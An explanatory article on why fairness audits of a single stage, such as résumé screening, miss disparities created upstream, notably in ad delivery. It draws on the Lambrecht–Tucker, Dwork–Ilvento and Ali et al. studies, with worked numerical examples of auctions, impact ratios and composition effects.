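# Why auditing one component misses harms introduced by upstream optimization stages

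## How an opportunity reaches a person, and what an audit of one stage measures

A component audit evaluates one model or one decision step, given the inputs that reach it. Employers, regulators and researchers use such audits to check automated systems for unequal treatment. An auditor might test whether a résumé-screening program passes women and men at similar rates. But the program is seldom the only stage. A job ad, a loan offer or an answer from an AI assistant goes through several stages before it affects anyone, and different organisations often tune those stages for different goals. An optimization stage selects, ranks or adjusts to maximize some measure, such as clicks or user approval. It is an upstream stage if it acts before the audited step and determines what reaches that step. Any inequality an upstream stage creates is already part of the auditor's input.

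An auditor can therefore correctly find nothing wrong with one stage while the system as a whole treats groups very unequally. An end-to-end evaluation measures the final outcome for everyone eligible at the start, across all stages. It is harder to carry out, in large part because the records are usually split among several companies. A component audit still shows whether a stage treats everyone who reaches it alike, which an employer buying a screening tool has good reason to want to know. But the result is misleading when people take it as a judgment of the whole path.

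### From an opening to a hire

Suppose a company advertises for warehouse supervisors on Facebook. Ali, Korolova and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination through optimization*, divide advertising on such platforms into ad creation, where the advertiser makes the choices, and ad delivery, where the platform does.

During ad creation, the company supplies a headline, text and images, sets a budget, and chooses which people are eligible to see the ad, which is called targeting. The platform limits that choice. For example, Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, does not allow gender criteria for employment ads, as its engineers Timmaraju, Zeng and colleagues explained in *Towards Fairness in Personalized Ads Using Impression Variance Aware Reinforcement Learning* (2023). The advertiser also picks an objective for the platform to pursue, such as views, clicks or "conversions" (sales that follow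 from a click).

Ad delivery is the platform's choice of which eligible people see an ad. It determines each person's exposure, meaning whether, or how often, they see the opportunity. An exposure skew is a difference in make-up between the people who see an ad and the people eligible to see it.

The steps after that happen outside the platform. Some of the people who see the ad apply. A screening program, which the employer usually buys from a vendor, scores or filters the applications, and a recruiter or manager chooses among those that remain.

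| Stage | Who controls it | What it selects for |
|---|---|---|
| Targeting | Employer, within the platform's rules | People the employer wants to reach |
| Ad delivery | Platform | The advertiser's objective, plus the user's experience of the ad |
| Application | The person who sees the ad | That person's own interest and confidence |
| Automated screening | Employer and software vendor | Predicted fit with the job |
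| Human choice | Recruiter or manager | Judgment of the remaining candidates |

Nobody in the table is responsible for checking the final result for everyone who was eligible. The employer never learns which eligible people did not see the ad, and the platform has no particular reason to know whom the employer hired.

### The ad auction

Delivery itself happens in stages, starting when a user scrolls towards a spot where an ad could go. Meta (2024) described a retrieval step that reduces tens of millions of candidate ads to a few thousand, after which larger ranking models predict the value of each to the user and the advertiser. An audit of the final ranking alone would miss the ads that retrieval had dropped.

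The surviving ads compete in an auction for the spot. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give the formula by which Meta compares them:

**Total value = advertiser's bid × estimated action rate + ad quality score**

The estimated action rate is the platform's prediction of how likely this user is to do what the advertiser wants, such as click on the ad. The quality score is an estimate of how good the ad's content is, including its image and text.

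Suppose the warehouse ad carries a bid of $10 per click and a quality score worth 5 cents. The platform predicts a 2% chance that Daniel will click and a 1% chance that Maria will, so the ad's total value is 25 cents for Daniel and 15 cents for Maria. If a rival ad is worth 20 cents for both of them, Daniel sees the job and Maria sees the rival, even though the employer targeted them identically and bid the same for both. Because the ad with the highest total value wins, a modest difference in predictions can determine whether a person sees the job at all. If the predictions are lower for women on average, women will see the job less often, and the gap in exposure may be much wider than the gap in the predictions.

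The word "bid" suggests more control than the employer really has. An advertiser generally specifies a budget and leaves the platform to bid for each user. Under the lowest-cost option in Meta's *Bid Strategy*, a page of its developer documentation from June 2026, the company "automatically bids on your behalf". Meta's *Bidding overview*, from the same month, describes an effective bid that the platform calculates from the advertiser's strategy, the amount offered and the probability of getting the chosen result. According to Imana and colleagues, Meta's machine learning controls all three terms of the formula, and the advertiser cannot see them. (Timmaraju and colleagues write the formula more simply, as advertiser bid plus quality bid. Their advertiser bid is the value to the advertiser of one impression, that is, one showing of the ad, so it presumably includes the estimated action rate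 already.)

Other rules also affect who sees which ads. Ali and colleagues note that platforms avoid showing one advertiser's ads to the same person in quick succession, and that they may spread a budget evenly over the campaign. If other advertisers bid high for a group, an employer with a small budget will also lose more of the auctions for that group, even when the platform predicts equal interest from everyone.

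Relevance seems a reasonable defence of all this for shoe or holiday ads, but it is a weaker one for job ads. An employer gains nothing by paying to reach people who will never apply. But a person who never sees an opening can't show interest in it, and the platform bases its prediction on how that person and similar people behaved in the past. In 2019, Ali and colleagues measured large skews in ad delivery on Facebook even with neutral targeting.

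### Selection rates and the four-fifths benchmark

Auditors of hiring tools mostly rely on selection rates and impact ratios. A selection rate is the share of a group entering a stage that passes it. An impact ratio is one group's selection rate divided by that of the group with the highest rate. In San José State University's *"4/5 Rule" Example*, a teaching handout, an employer selects 40 of 100 male applicants and 30 of 50 female applicants. The selection rates are 0.40 and 0.60, so the impact ratio for men is 0.40 ÷ 0.60, or about 0.67.

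In the United States, impact ratios are usually judged against the four-fifths benchmark, a rule of thumb that treats a ratio below 0.80 as a sign of possible adverse impact. The men in the handout have a ratio of 0.67, which is below that threshold. The benchmark comes from the 1978 Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which are part of the regulations of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC, 2024), the agency that enforces federal law on job discrimination.

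Under the guidelines, adverse impact depends on more than the ratio of selection rates. A smaller gap can still count if it is both statistically and practically significant, or if the employer's conduct discouraged one group from applying. A larger gap may not count if the numbers are small and the difference is not statistically significant, or if special recruiting made the pool of minority or female candidates atypical. So the drafters knew in 1978 that a selection rate depends on who applies. The EEOC's *Title VII and AI* (2023) discussed how existing requirements may apply to selection tools that use AI. Title VII is the part of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 that covers employment.

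The benchmark's official standing is now in doubt. In June 2026 the Justice Department issued an opinion that the EEOC's guidelines on disparate impact are unconstitutional. Disparate impact is the doctrine that a practice can be unlawful because of its unequal results, whatever the employer intended. The opinion covers the Uniform Guidelines but lacks the force of law, according to Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026), a law firm's note to clients. The EEOC also plans to rescind the Uniform Guidelines, and Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the proposal has gone to the White House for review. National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026) gave projected dates of November 2026 for final action and January 2027 for the rescission to take effect, and said that Title VII's disparate-impact framework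 would remain in force. Whatever happens to the guidelines, selection rates and impact ratios remain useful measurements, and 0.80 remains a convenient benchmark.

### Multiplying the rates along the path

To get from eligible to hired, a person has to pass every stage. For any group, the end-to-end rate is therefore a product:

**share hired, of those eligible = (share shown the ad, of those eligible) × (share who apply, of those shown it) × (share who pass screening, of those who apply) × (share hired, of those who pass)**

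Each factor is conditional on passing the previous stage. The screening rate covers only applicants, so it excludes people who never saw the ad.

Suppose the platform shows the ad to 4,000 of 10,000 eligible men and 1,000 of 10,000 eligible women. In both groups, 5% of those who see it apply, and the screening program passes 20% of applicants.

| | Men | Women | Women's rate ÷ men's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
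| Eligible | 10,000 | 10,000 | |
| See the ad | 4,000 (40%) | 1,000 (10%) | 0.25 |
| Apply | 200 (5%) | 50 (5%) | 1.0 |
| Pass screening | 40 (20%) | 10 (20%) | 1.0 |
| End to end | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.25 |

The screening auditor reports an impact ratio of 1.0, the best possible result, but the ratio from eligibility to the end of screening is 0.25, far below four-fifths. If a manager then hires one in ten of the remaining candidates from each group, four men and one woman get jobs.

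The auditor has made no mistake here, and the vendor could not sensibly fix the problem. To pass as many women as men, the screening program would have to accept 40 of the 50 women, or 80%, but only 20% of the men. It would then fail its audit for treating applicants very differently by sex. The gap arose in ad delivery, and only a change in delivery can remove it without creating a new gap at a later stage.

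An auditor might notice that 200 men and only 50 women applied. That is a fair reason to ask questions, but the employer's applicant figures don't show whether fewer women saw the ad or a smaller share of those who saw it applied. If the platform had shown the ad to 4,000 women and 1.25% of them had applied, the pool would also have contained 50 women. To distinguish unequal exposure from unequal interest, the auditor needs the platform's records of who saw the ad, or an experiment that recovers the same information from outside.

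### Where a component audit goes wrong

The warehouse audit was misleading because its **denominator** was the number of applicants, which excluded the women whom the platform had passed over. Measuring the screening stage more precisely would not have helped, since a larger sample of applicants would still have excluded them. An evaluator has to start with the people who were eligible, and who counts as eligible depends on the definition used. In the legal settlement that Imana and colleagues studied, the eligible audience consists of users who fit the advertiser's targeting and have received at least one ad on Meta in the past thirty days, which leaves out anyone who does not use Meta's platforms.

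Small gaps multiply across stages, so a threshold designed for one decision is too loose to apply separately to each stage of a long path, even if every audit is accurate. Suppose that men pass each of three stages at a rate of 50% and women at 45%. Each stage has an impact ratio of 0.9, which is above the 0.80 benchmark. But 12.5% of the men and about 9.1% of the women pass all three, a ratio of 0.73. After two stages the ratio would still be 0.81. To be sure of a final ratio of at least 0.80, each stage would need a ratio of about 0.93 on a three-stage path and about 0.96 on a five-stage path.

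Multiplying the stage ratios works only if the same group's rate is the numerator at every stage. Auditors normally divide each group's rate by the highest group's rate, so an impact ratio never exceeds 1.0, and a list of such ratios can conceal gaps that cancel. If one stage passes women at half the men's rate and the next passes men at half the women's rate, both stages fail an audit, yet the two groups have the same overall pass rate. Under the "bottom line" section of the Uniform Guidelines, an employer whose total selection process shows an adverse impact should examine the individual components. If the total shows none, the agencies will usually not act against a single component, though they keep exceptions, for example for requirements that courts have already found unrelated to the job. But the total is the selection process for a job, and the usual calculation, as in the San José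 handout, starts with applicants.

Finally, **stages interact**, so a change in one stage can alter the rates at another. The product rule still holds, but a rate measured before the change may no longer be accurate. Suppose a screening program passes 40% of experienced men but 30% of experienced women, and 10% of inexperienced men but 5% of inexperienced women. Suppose also that, among women, the platform shows the ad mostly to those with long experience, so 60% of female applicants are experienced, compared with a third of male applicants. Both groups then pass at exactly 20%, and the auditor reports a ratio of 1.0 even though the program disadvantages women at every level of experience.

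If the platform later broadens its delivery so that a third of the female applicants are experienced too, the women's pass rate drops to 13.3% and the ratio to 0.67, even though the screening program has not changed. An auditor who compared applicants of equal experience would have caught the problem earlier, provided the records included experience and the auditor thought to check it. The overall ratio measured the program and its applicant pool together, so it stopped being valid when the pool changed.

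Later stages can also influence earlier ones. Ali and colleagues describe how platforms track users' responses to an ad and use that history to steer later ads. A weak early response from one group can therefore reduce what that group sees afterwards. A system can also be unfair as a whole even when each part satisfies a formal definition of fairness, a result that Imana and colleagues credit to the computer scientists Cynthia Dwork and Christina Ilvento.

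## Fair advertisers competing for one ad slot

In the auction example, the platform showed the warehouse job to Daniel and not to Maria because it predicted she was less likely to click. But a woman can miss a job ad even when she is more likely than a man to click on it, if other advertisers pay more to reach her. *Algorithmic Bias?* (Lambrecht and Tucker, 2019) describes a field test on Facebook in which this seems to have happened.

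### A careers ad in 191 countries

The two marketing researchers worked with a small website about careers in science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM). Its ad was a picture with the words "Information about STEM careers". The website ran a separate campaign in each of 191 countries, each targeting men and women over 18, with a maximum bid of 20 cents per click. It paused a campaign once more than 5,000 people had seen the ad. In 29 countries the ad had not reached that many people within a week, so the website raised its bid there, to at most 60 cents.

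Facebook showed the ad to over 20% more men than women. The gap was widest in the middle of working life, as the counts of impressions make clear:

| Age | Impressions, men | Impressions, women | Men ÷ women | Click rate, men | Click rate, women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–24 | 746,719 | 649,590 | 1.15 | 0.15% | 0.18% |
| 25–34 | 662,996 | 495,996 | 1.34 | 0.13% | 0.15% |
| 35–44 | 412,457 | 283,596 | 1.45 | 0.12% | 0.17% |
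| 45–54 | 307,701 | 224,809 | 1.37 | 0.13% | 0.18% |
| 55–64 | 209,608 | 176,454 | 1.19 | 0.15% | 0.21% |
| 65+ | 192,317 | 153,470 | 1.25 | 0.16% | 0.21% |

Women clicked more often than men at every age. Across all the campaigns, the average click rate was 0.167% for women and 0.131% for men, so a platform optimizing only for clicks should have shown the ads more often to women.

Lambrecht and Tucker checked several other explanations. Women made up 54% of Facebook's US users and liked and commented on more posts than men did, so they were not scarce on the site. On the available data, local attitudes to women's work did not explain the gap either, since the number of people reached had no significant link to World Bank measures of women's employment, schooling and legal equality. That check is fairly weak because the equality index covered only 42 countries and the researchers grouped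 countries without data with the low scorers. When they repeated it using impressions instead of people reached, two measures became significant. The gap was wider where more women worked and narrower where more women had secondary schooling.

Men made 3,570 clicks and women 3,507, as if Facebook had been aiming for equal numbers from each. The researchers looked for similar balancing across age groups and found none.

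The researchers settled on price as the explanation for why fewer women saw the STEM ad. The bids that Facebook suggested to advertisers averaged 45 cents, and were about 5 cents higher for women than for men. The premium was concentrated among women aged 25 to 44, who were also among those most underexposed to the ad. This explanation is compatible with the fact that the website that placed the ad paid about 12 cents per click for both sexes. With the same maximum bid for everyone, the website would have lost the more expensive auctions, and its average price covers only the auctions it won. Data from a separate online retailer suggest that women cost more because they are more likely than men to put something in their shopping carts after clicking on an ad.

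Smaller US tests on Google's display network, Instagram and Twitter also produced more impressions for men than for women. The gap on Instagram was large (9,595 to 1,560), but men there also clicked more often, so predicted interest may explain some of it.

The gap in exposure is well established because it comes from Facebook's own counts, but its cause is less certain. Lambrecht and Tucker tested one ad, could not see the auctions, and call their evidence on competing bids "suggestive rather than conclusive". Ali and colleagues later tested the effect of an advertiser's budget on Facebook directly. If competing bids do explain the gap, no audit of a single advertiser would have found the problem, because the website targeted everyone and a retailer that pays more for its best customers is doing nothing unusual. Lambrecht and Tucker doubt that publishing the platform's code would have helped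 either, because a regulator would have found only a program that keeps advertisers' costs down.

### Two fair bids and an unfair result

A year earlier, Dwork and Ilvento (2018), in *Fairness Under Composition*, had shown mathematically that such results do not require an unfair advertiser. Composition is the joining of several decision procedures into one system. Their starting point is **individual fairness**, the principle that people who are similar for the purposes of a task should have similar chances. Each task, such as advertising a job, comes with a metric D, which gives every pair of people a distance between 0 and 1. A classifier is a procedure, possibly random, that answers yes or no for each person. It is individually fair if, for every pair u and v,

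**|p(u) − p(v)| ≤ D(u, v)**

where p(u) is the probability of a yes for u. If two people are equally qualified for a job, their distance is 0 and their chances must be identical. The theory takes the metric as given, although Dwork and Ilvento acknowledge that finding one is the main obstacle to using the definition in practice.

When there are several tasks, each has its own metric, and *multiple-task fairness* requires the inequality to hold for every task separately. The **single-slot composition problem** is to achieve this when the system can choose only one task or none for each person, as when a web page has room for one ad.

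The obvious approach resembles an auction. Each advertiser decides whether to bid on a person, and if more than one does, a tie-breaking rule picks the winner. The rule may be random and may differ from person to person. Call a task's metric non-trivial if some pairs of people are neither identical nor as different as possible under it. Theorem 1 shows that for any two tasks with non-trivial metrics and any tie-breaking rule, there are classifiers that are individually fair in isolation but violate multiple-task fairness when combined this way.

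The proof sketch takes the simplest case, in which one advertiser always wins ties. Say that this is a household-goods advertiser and that the other is advertising a job. Choose two people, u and v, who are equally qualified for the job but differ in their interest in household goods. Write g for the household advertiser's probability of bidding and j for the job advertiser's. A person sees the job ad only if the household advertiser does not bid and the job advertiser does:

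**P(u sees the job ad) = (1 − g(u)) × j(u)**

Because u and v are equally qualified, a fair job advertiser must bid on both with the same probability j. The difference between their chances of seeing the ad is therefore

**(1 − g(u)) × j − (1 − g(v)) × j = j × (g(v) − g(u))**

This difference is nonzero if the job advertiser ever bids on them and the household advertiser treats them differently. But the job metric allows no difference, so the combined system is unfair.

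Suppose the household advertiser bids on u with probability 0.6 and on v with probability 0.2, a difference allowed under its own metric. The job advertiser bids on each with probability 0.5. Then u sees the job ad with probability 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 and v sees it with probability 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, so v is twice as likely to see the ad even though the job advertiser treated them alike.

Breaking ties with a coin toss helps, but not enough, because u's chance of seeing the job ad becomes 0.35 and v's becomes 0.45. Always letting the job ad win would solve this particular case. Both people would see it with probability 0.5, and their chances of seeing the household ad would be 0.3 and 0.1, still within that ad's metric's limit. The theorem rules out only a tie-breaking rule that works for every pair of fair advertisers. With jobs first, people equally interested in household goods could see different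 numbers of household ads because their job qualifications differ. Few people would mind that, but it is harder to decide which ad should come first when a job ad competes with a mortgage ad. In a real auction, priority goes to whoever offers the platform the highest total value.

### Choosing the advertiser first

Dwork and Ilvento's repair, *RandomizeThenClassify*, removes the competition between advertisers. The platform draws one advertiser at random and runs only that advertiser's classifier. If that classifier returns a no, the slot stays empty. The odds are the same for every person, so the draw scales everyone's chance of seeing a given ad by the same factor and cannot widen the gap between any two people's chances.

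In the example, with each advertiser drawn half the time, u and v both see the job ad with probability 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

| | u | v |
|---|---|---|
| Job ad, household advertiser wins ties | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Job ad, after the repair | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Household ad, household advertiser wins ties | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Household ad, after the repair | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Empty slot, household advertiser wins ties | 0.20 | 0.40 |
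| Empty slot, after the repair | 0.45 | 0.65 |

A platform could adopt this without asking advertisers to coordinate or to change their classifiers. But the household advertiser loses half its showings, and more slots go unused. The gap between u's and v's chances of seeing the job ad also narrows mostly because v's chance falls, rather than because u's rises. The platform can't offer an unused slot to the other advertiser, because the household advertiser's choices would again determine who was left for the job ad, and the job ad's chances would return to 0.35 and 0.45, as with the coin toss.

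In Dwork and Ilvento's simulation, the repair cut the value of the outcome, measured by each task's own objective, by about 50%. Making each classifier 10% more likely to return a positive decision reduced the loss to about 40%. An ad platform seems very unlikely to accept either loss, and Dwork and Ilvento say that practical adoption will probably need better mechanisms.

### When an unequal bid makes the outcome equal

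A system can also be fair when its parts look unfair on their own. Suppose the job advertiser knows that the household advertiser's bidding leaves person u available with probability 0.4 and person v with probability 0.8. Dwork and Ilvento give a procedure that finds the person least likely to be available and scales down everyone else's chances to match. Here the job advertiser would keep bidding on u with probability 0.5 but cut its probability of bidding on v to 0.25. Each person would then see the job ad with probability 0.2.

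This is leveling down, which reduces a gap by making the better-served side worse off without helping the other. A better option here is for the job advertiser to always bid on u and bid on v half the time, so that both see the ad with probability 0.4.

An auditor who tested only the job advertiser would flag either correction, because the advertiser bids on two equally qualified people at very different rates. If u and v stood for two groups, the ratio of 0.5 would fall far below the four-fifths benchmark. This would be a false alarm, since the unequal bids make the exposure equal. Component audits can therefore pass a part that helps produce an unfair result or fail one that prevents it.

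Lambrecht and Tucker encountered a rule of this kind. After their field test, they tried to run the STEM ad as separate campaigns for men and women, so that the website could pay whatever it took to reach equal numbers of each. Facebook rejected the single-gender ad, citing federal law on job discrimination. The rule stops employers from hiding jobs from women, but it also blocked this attempt to reach more women. The researchers suggest that platforms could instead offer to equalize an ad's impressions across groups.

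However, a good reason not to let advertisers make such corrections freely is that a correction is only right for the competition it was designed for. If the household campaign ended, the job advertiser that always bids on u and bids on v half the time would show the job to u twice as often as to v. Advertisers would also need to know how a competitor behaves, which they rarely do, and the approach fails for anyone whom the competitor always claims.

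### College places, loan queues and missing mothers

For many opportunities, people need only one yes. A student needs one college place, and a home buyer needs one mortgage. Dwork and Ilvento call this the "OR" of several decisions. Suppose two students apply to the same two colleges. Each college admits the first student with probability 0.5 and the second with probability 0.01, and the difference in their qualifications justifies exactly that gap of 0.49. The first student's chance of at least one offer is 1 − 0.5² = 0.75, and the second's is 1 − 0.99², or about 0.02. The gap is now 0.73, although both colleges were fair.

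With enough applications, such students' chances of at least one admission converge again as both approach certainty. If their chances per application are 0.5 and 0.1, the gap stays above its original size from the second application to the eighth, a range that includes many real applicants. The unfairness is worse if one of two equally qualified students can afford more application fees. The paper also gives a condition that avoids the problem. If everyone already has at least an even chance of one yes, adding another fair classifier that accepts each person at least half the time preserves fairness.

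Dwork and Ilvento think advertising is less exposed to this problem because people get many chances to see an ad, assuming the system does not consistently exclude anyone. If the slots in the job example were independent, after ten of them u would have seen the job at least once with probability 0.89 and v with probability 0.99. Real slots are not independent, though, because a platform that rates someone as expensive or unlikely to click will probably do so the next time as well.

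An upstream stage can also cause harm without being designed to favor anyone. In another of their examples, a bank scores loan applicants fairly, and its loan officers see only the scores, but the officers' software happens to sort the applications by surname. If the bank has a limited number of loans to give, applicants named Adams or Alvarez are more likely to get one than applicants named Zhang or Zou.

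Statistics for broad groups can also hide unequal outcomes within them. Dwork and Ilvento describe household-goods advertisers that bid heavily for new mothers. An employer notices that its job ad is reaching too few women, so it raises its bids for all women. It then wins more auctions for women without young children but still loses the auctions for new mothers.

Equal exposure for men and women can hide the complete exclusion of a subgroup. Suppose that the ad reaches 500 of 1,000 qualified men. Of 1,000 qualified women, 400 are new mothers, for whom the household advertisers always outbid the employer, and the ad reaches 300 of the other 600. The employer then raises its bids until the ad reaches 500 of those 600. Men and women now have equal exposure, at 50% each, but no new mothers have seen the ad. The employer may be unable to find this out, since it probably holds no data on who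 has children and may not be allowed to collect any. In Lambrecht and Tucker's data, the women with the highest price premium were of an age at which many have young children, but Facebook's figures did not identify parents.

### How often fair parts fail together

Theorem 1 guarantees that some fair advertisers will produce an unfair combination under any tie-breaking rule, but not that such cases are common or serious. Dwork and Ilvento explored this by simulating students who could be invited to either a seminar or a free pizza lunch held at the same time. They generated groups of 100 students, drawing qualifications for each event independently, and built individually fair classifiers that favoured the best-qualified students. They then combined the classifiers under different tie-breaking rules and counted the pairs of students whose chances differed by more than the metric allowed.

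| Who wins a tie | Invitation affected | Pairs over the limit | Average excess | Largest excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pizza always | Seminar | 19.8% | 0.069 | 0.387 |
| Seminar always | Pizza | 23.0% | 0.061 | 0.350 |
| Coin toss | Pizza | 20.5% | 0.030 | 0.173 |
| Coin toss | Seminar | 14.0% | 0.034 | 0.185 |
| Pizza more often for students better qualified for it | Pizza | 41.8% | 0.032 | 0.115 |
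| Same rule | Seminar | 21.0% | 0.067 | 0.413 |

The excesses are differences in probability, and the last column averages the largest one from each run. Violations were common and mostly small, but a few students lost a great deal, with an excess above 0.55 in the worst runs. Randomizing the ties roughly halved the size of the violations but spread them to both events. The students are artificial, and the classifiers were designed to separate good candidates from weak ones as far as the metric allowed, which leaves little room for any extra difference. The simulation makes it implausible that violations are rare, but it doesn't show how frequent they are on Facebook.

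*Practical Compositional Fairness* (Wang, Thain and colleagues, 2019) offers more encouraging evidence from a working system. It studied recommender systems at Google, where separate teams often build models whose scores the system then multiplies. The paper first shows that the problem can arise, using four books ranked by predicted click rate times predicted rating. The two books by non-white authors score 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04 and 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04, and the two by white authors score 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06 and 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06. Ranking by either prediction alone puts one non-white author first and the other last, with the white authors between them, but ranking by the product puts both white authors ahead of both non-white authors.

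But on several datasets, including one from a large recommender system in use, Wang and colleagues at Google found that making each component fairer separately achieved most of the improvement needed for a fair final ranking. Improving only one component was not enough. Work on components can therefore be worthwhile despite the theorem. The finding may not apply to the ad slot, though, where rival advertisers pursue different tasks and no single team can adjust all their systems. And the researchers could confirm that the component repairs had worked only by measuring the final ranking.

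Multiple-task fairness is also a debatable standard. Ilvento herself came to think it too strict across categories of ads and too lenient within a category. Chawla, Ilvento and Jagadeesan (2019), in *Multi-Category Fairness in Sponsored Search Auctions*, imagine two people equally qualified for a credit card, one of whom is also looking for daycare. Equalizing their credit ads would mean showing the parent fewer useful daycare ads or withholding good credit offers from the other person, which benefits neither. Within a category, if Alice's chance of seeing each of ten well-paid jobs is two percentage points lower than Bob's, each gap may be permissible, but the gaps add up to 20 points.

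Chawla and colleagues therefore set two conditions. Across categories, each person should see at least as many ads of the kinds they care about as anyone else does. Within a category, similar people should have similar chances of seeing any *set* of ads, such as all the well-paid jobs. They construct auctions that meet both conditions while keeping the total value of the winning bids fairly high, as long as advertisers do not bid very differently on similar people.

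Under the first of these tests, whether the earlier example is fair depends on what u wants. When the household advertiser wins ties, u sees one ad or the other with probability 0.8, compared with 0.6 for v. If u is glad to see both kinds of ad and v wants only job ads, neither has reason to envy the other. If u also wants only job ads, u has reason to envy v. An ad auction does not directly measure that preference. In Lambrecht and Tucker's account, women saw fewer STEM ads because retailers valued their attention, and the women who did see the ad clicked on it more often than men did.

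## Facebook's ad delivery in 2019: how the skew was traced to the platform

Lambrecht and Tucker could only infer why more men than women saw their STEM ad. Ali and colleagues ran hundreds of ads on Facebook, changing one feature at a time so that they could trace a difference in the audience to that feature. They spent more than $8,500 and used only the tools that Facebook gives every paying advertiser.

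When the US Department of Housing and Urban Development sued Facebook in March 2019 over discrimination in housing ads, the company denied that its delivery system was at fault and said the department had "no evidence" of the system's role. Until then, the public argument had mostly been about targeting. In 2016, for instance, ProPublica journalists bought housing ads that excluded users with certain "ethnic affinities".

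### Pairing the ads

An ad's audience can skew towards men even if the platform ignores the ad's content. The advertiser may have targeted more men, more men may be online at that hour, or other advertisers may be bidding more for women. Ali and colleagues controlled for all three by running pairs of ads at the same time that differed in one feature, so that they could trace a difference in delivery to that feature. If both ads have the same targeting, budget and bidding strategy, the same people are eligible to see them and they face the same rival bids. A platform that ignored content would then deliver them to similar audiences. Imana and colleagues, who later adapted the method, credit Ali and colleagues with developing it.

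An ad's audience may be uneven because one group uses Facebook more or costs more to reach, but those factors would tilt both ads' audiences the same way. The researchers therefore claimed a skew only when ads running side by side reached different mixes of people.

Most of the audiences for the gender tests came from random phone numbers. Facebook lets an advertiser upload a list of personal details and target the users who match it. The researchers generated 20 lists, each with a million valid North American numbers, and Facebook matched about 220,000 users to each. The lists differed only by chance, and because they did not overlap, copies of an ad sent to different lists could not bid against each other. Many of the early ads went to people outside North America, perhaps travellers or users who had registered with false numbers, so the researchers limited the audiences to people in the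 United States. They also repeated some tests on all adult US users, in case the lists had produced the result.

A typical ad ran for about six hours with a budget of $20 a day and the "traffic" objective, under which Facebook looks for people who will click on a link. The researchers collected Facebook's delivery figures every two minutes and compared audiences by the number of people reached, not by impressions. Imana and colleagues use an extreme example to show why this matters. If a platform shows a job ad once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman, men and women account for equal numbers of impressions, but 100 times as many men have seen the ad.

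### Inferring race from location

Facebook tells advertisers the gender, age and location of the people an ad reached, but not their race. Ali and colleagues got around this with North Carolina's voter records, which are public and include each voter's address and self-reported race. They sorted the state's most populous media regions (areas that the ratings company Nielsen defines as local television markets) into two sets. From each set they then took voters of only one race:

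| Media regions | Audience A | Audience B | Audience C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wilmington, Raleigh–Durham | 400,000 white voters | 400,000 Black voters | 900,002 white voters |
| Charlotte, Greensboro, Greenville–New Bern, Greenville–Spartanburg | 400,000 Black voters | 400,000 white voters | 892,097 Black voters |

Suppose that an ad sent to audience A reaches someone in Raleigh. Everyone on that list from Raleigh is white, so the researchers count the person as white. Someone whom the same ad reaches in Charlotte counts as Black. About 10% of delivery fell outside the chosen regions, where this inference fails, probably because people travel, move house or have outdated records. That share was fairly constant whatever the ad was for, so it is unlikely to have created differences between ads. (The first version of the paper wrongly put it at 40–50%.)

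The method's weakness is that race and location coincide within each audience. If people around Charlotte like luxury rentals more than people around Raleigh do, whatever their race, an ad sent to audience A will seem to favour Black users. Audience B swaps the locations, so the same ad would seem to favour white users. Running an ad on both audiences and combining the results should cancel most of the effect. Ali and colleagues did this for their housing ads but not for their job ads, which all went to audience C.

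To decide how large a difference counts, they calculated a 99% confidence interval for each audience, using a formula that the statisticians Alan Agresti and Brent Coull recommend:

**limits = [p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n)**

Here p is the share of men (or of white users) among the n people reached, and z is 2.576. Suppose one ad reaches 1,000 people, 60% of them men, and its pair reaches 1,000 people, 50% of them men. The intervals, 56.0% to 63.9% and 45.9% to 54.1%, do not overlap, so the difference is statistically significant. An overlap would not have settled the question, because two audiences can differ significantly even when their intervals overlap slightly. The researchers also checked their results with a standard test of the difference between two proportions.

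### Six budgets for one ad

The first experiment changed only the budget. The researchers ran the same ad with daily budgets of $1, $2, $5, $10, $20 and $50, with several copies at each level. Men made up over 55% of the people reached at very low budgets and under 45% at high budgets. The correlation between the budget and the share of men was −0.88 when the ads targeted all US users and −0.73 when they targeted the phone lists.

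This fits Lambrecht and Tucker's proposal that women cost more to reach. An auditor who checked only the targeting would have found no problem, because all six ads had equivalent audiences. The advertiser would also have had little reason to suspect one, because a budget appears to determine how many people an ad reaches, but here it also affected which people the ad reached.

In the later experiments, all the ads in a comparison had the same budget, so budget could not explain any difference between them.

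### The effect of the picture

Ali and colleagues next ran an ad for bodybuilding beside an ad for cosmetics, choosing the subjects for their stereotyped appeal. Neither ad targeted by gender. On average the audience for the bodybuilding ad was over 75% male, and the audience for the cosmetics ad was over 90% female. (Individual runs went further. In one comparison the shares of men were 91% and 5%.)

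To find out which part of the ads caused the skew, the researchers stripped a bodybuilding ad and a cosmetics ad down to a link and a blank white image. The audience was 48% men for the bare bodybuilding ad and 40% for the bare cosmetics ad, so the linked website alone had a small effect. Restoring the headline and text changed little, but restoring the picture brought back the full skew.

The researchers also swapped the pictures between the bodybuilding and cosmetics ads. The skew shrank but did not disappear. Of the two swapped ads, only the one with cosmetics text and a bodybuilding picture reached a nearly even audience.

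The skew was there from the beginning of each run, before users had had much chance to react. This suggests that Facebook's software was responding to the pictures themselves, which the earlier results don't prove on their own. The platform adjusts delivery as users respond, so those results could also have arisen if it had shown both ads evenly at first and men had then clicked on one and women on the other. In another test, the researchers let the original ads run for six hours and 32 minutes and then swapped the pictures. Within an hour the gender proportions had reversed, although neither men's nor women's click rates had changed significantly.

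### Pictures that only software could see

A stronger test needed ads that a computer could tell apart but a person could not. Many image formats store a transparency value for every pixel. The researchers took five pictures stereotypically of interest to men and five stereotypically of interest to women, and made a copy of each that was about 98% transparent. On a white background the copies look like blank squares, but the files still contain the pictures. The researchers could not use full transparency because Facebook's upload check rejected fully transparent images as duplicates.

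When the researchers chose "traffic" as the ad objective, Facebook adjusted the contrast, which made the hidden pictures visible. They therefore chose "reach", under which Facebook tries to show an ad to as many people as possible, and first targeted the ads at themselves to confirm that only white squares appeared.

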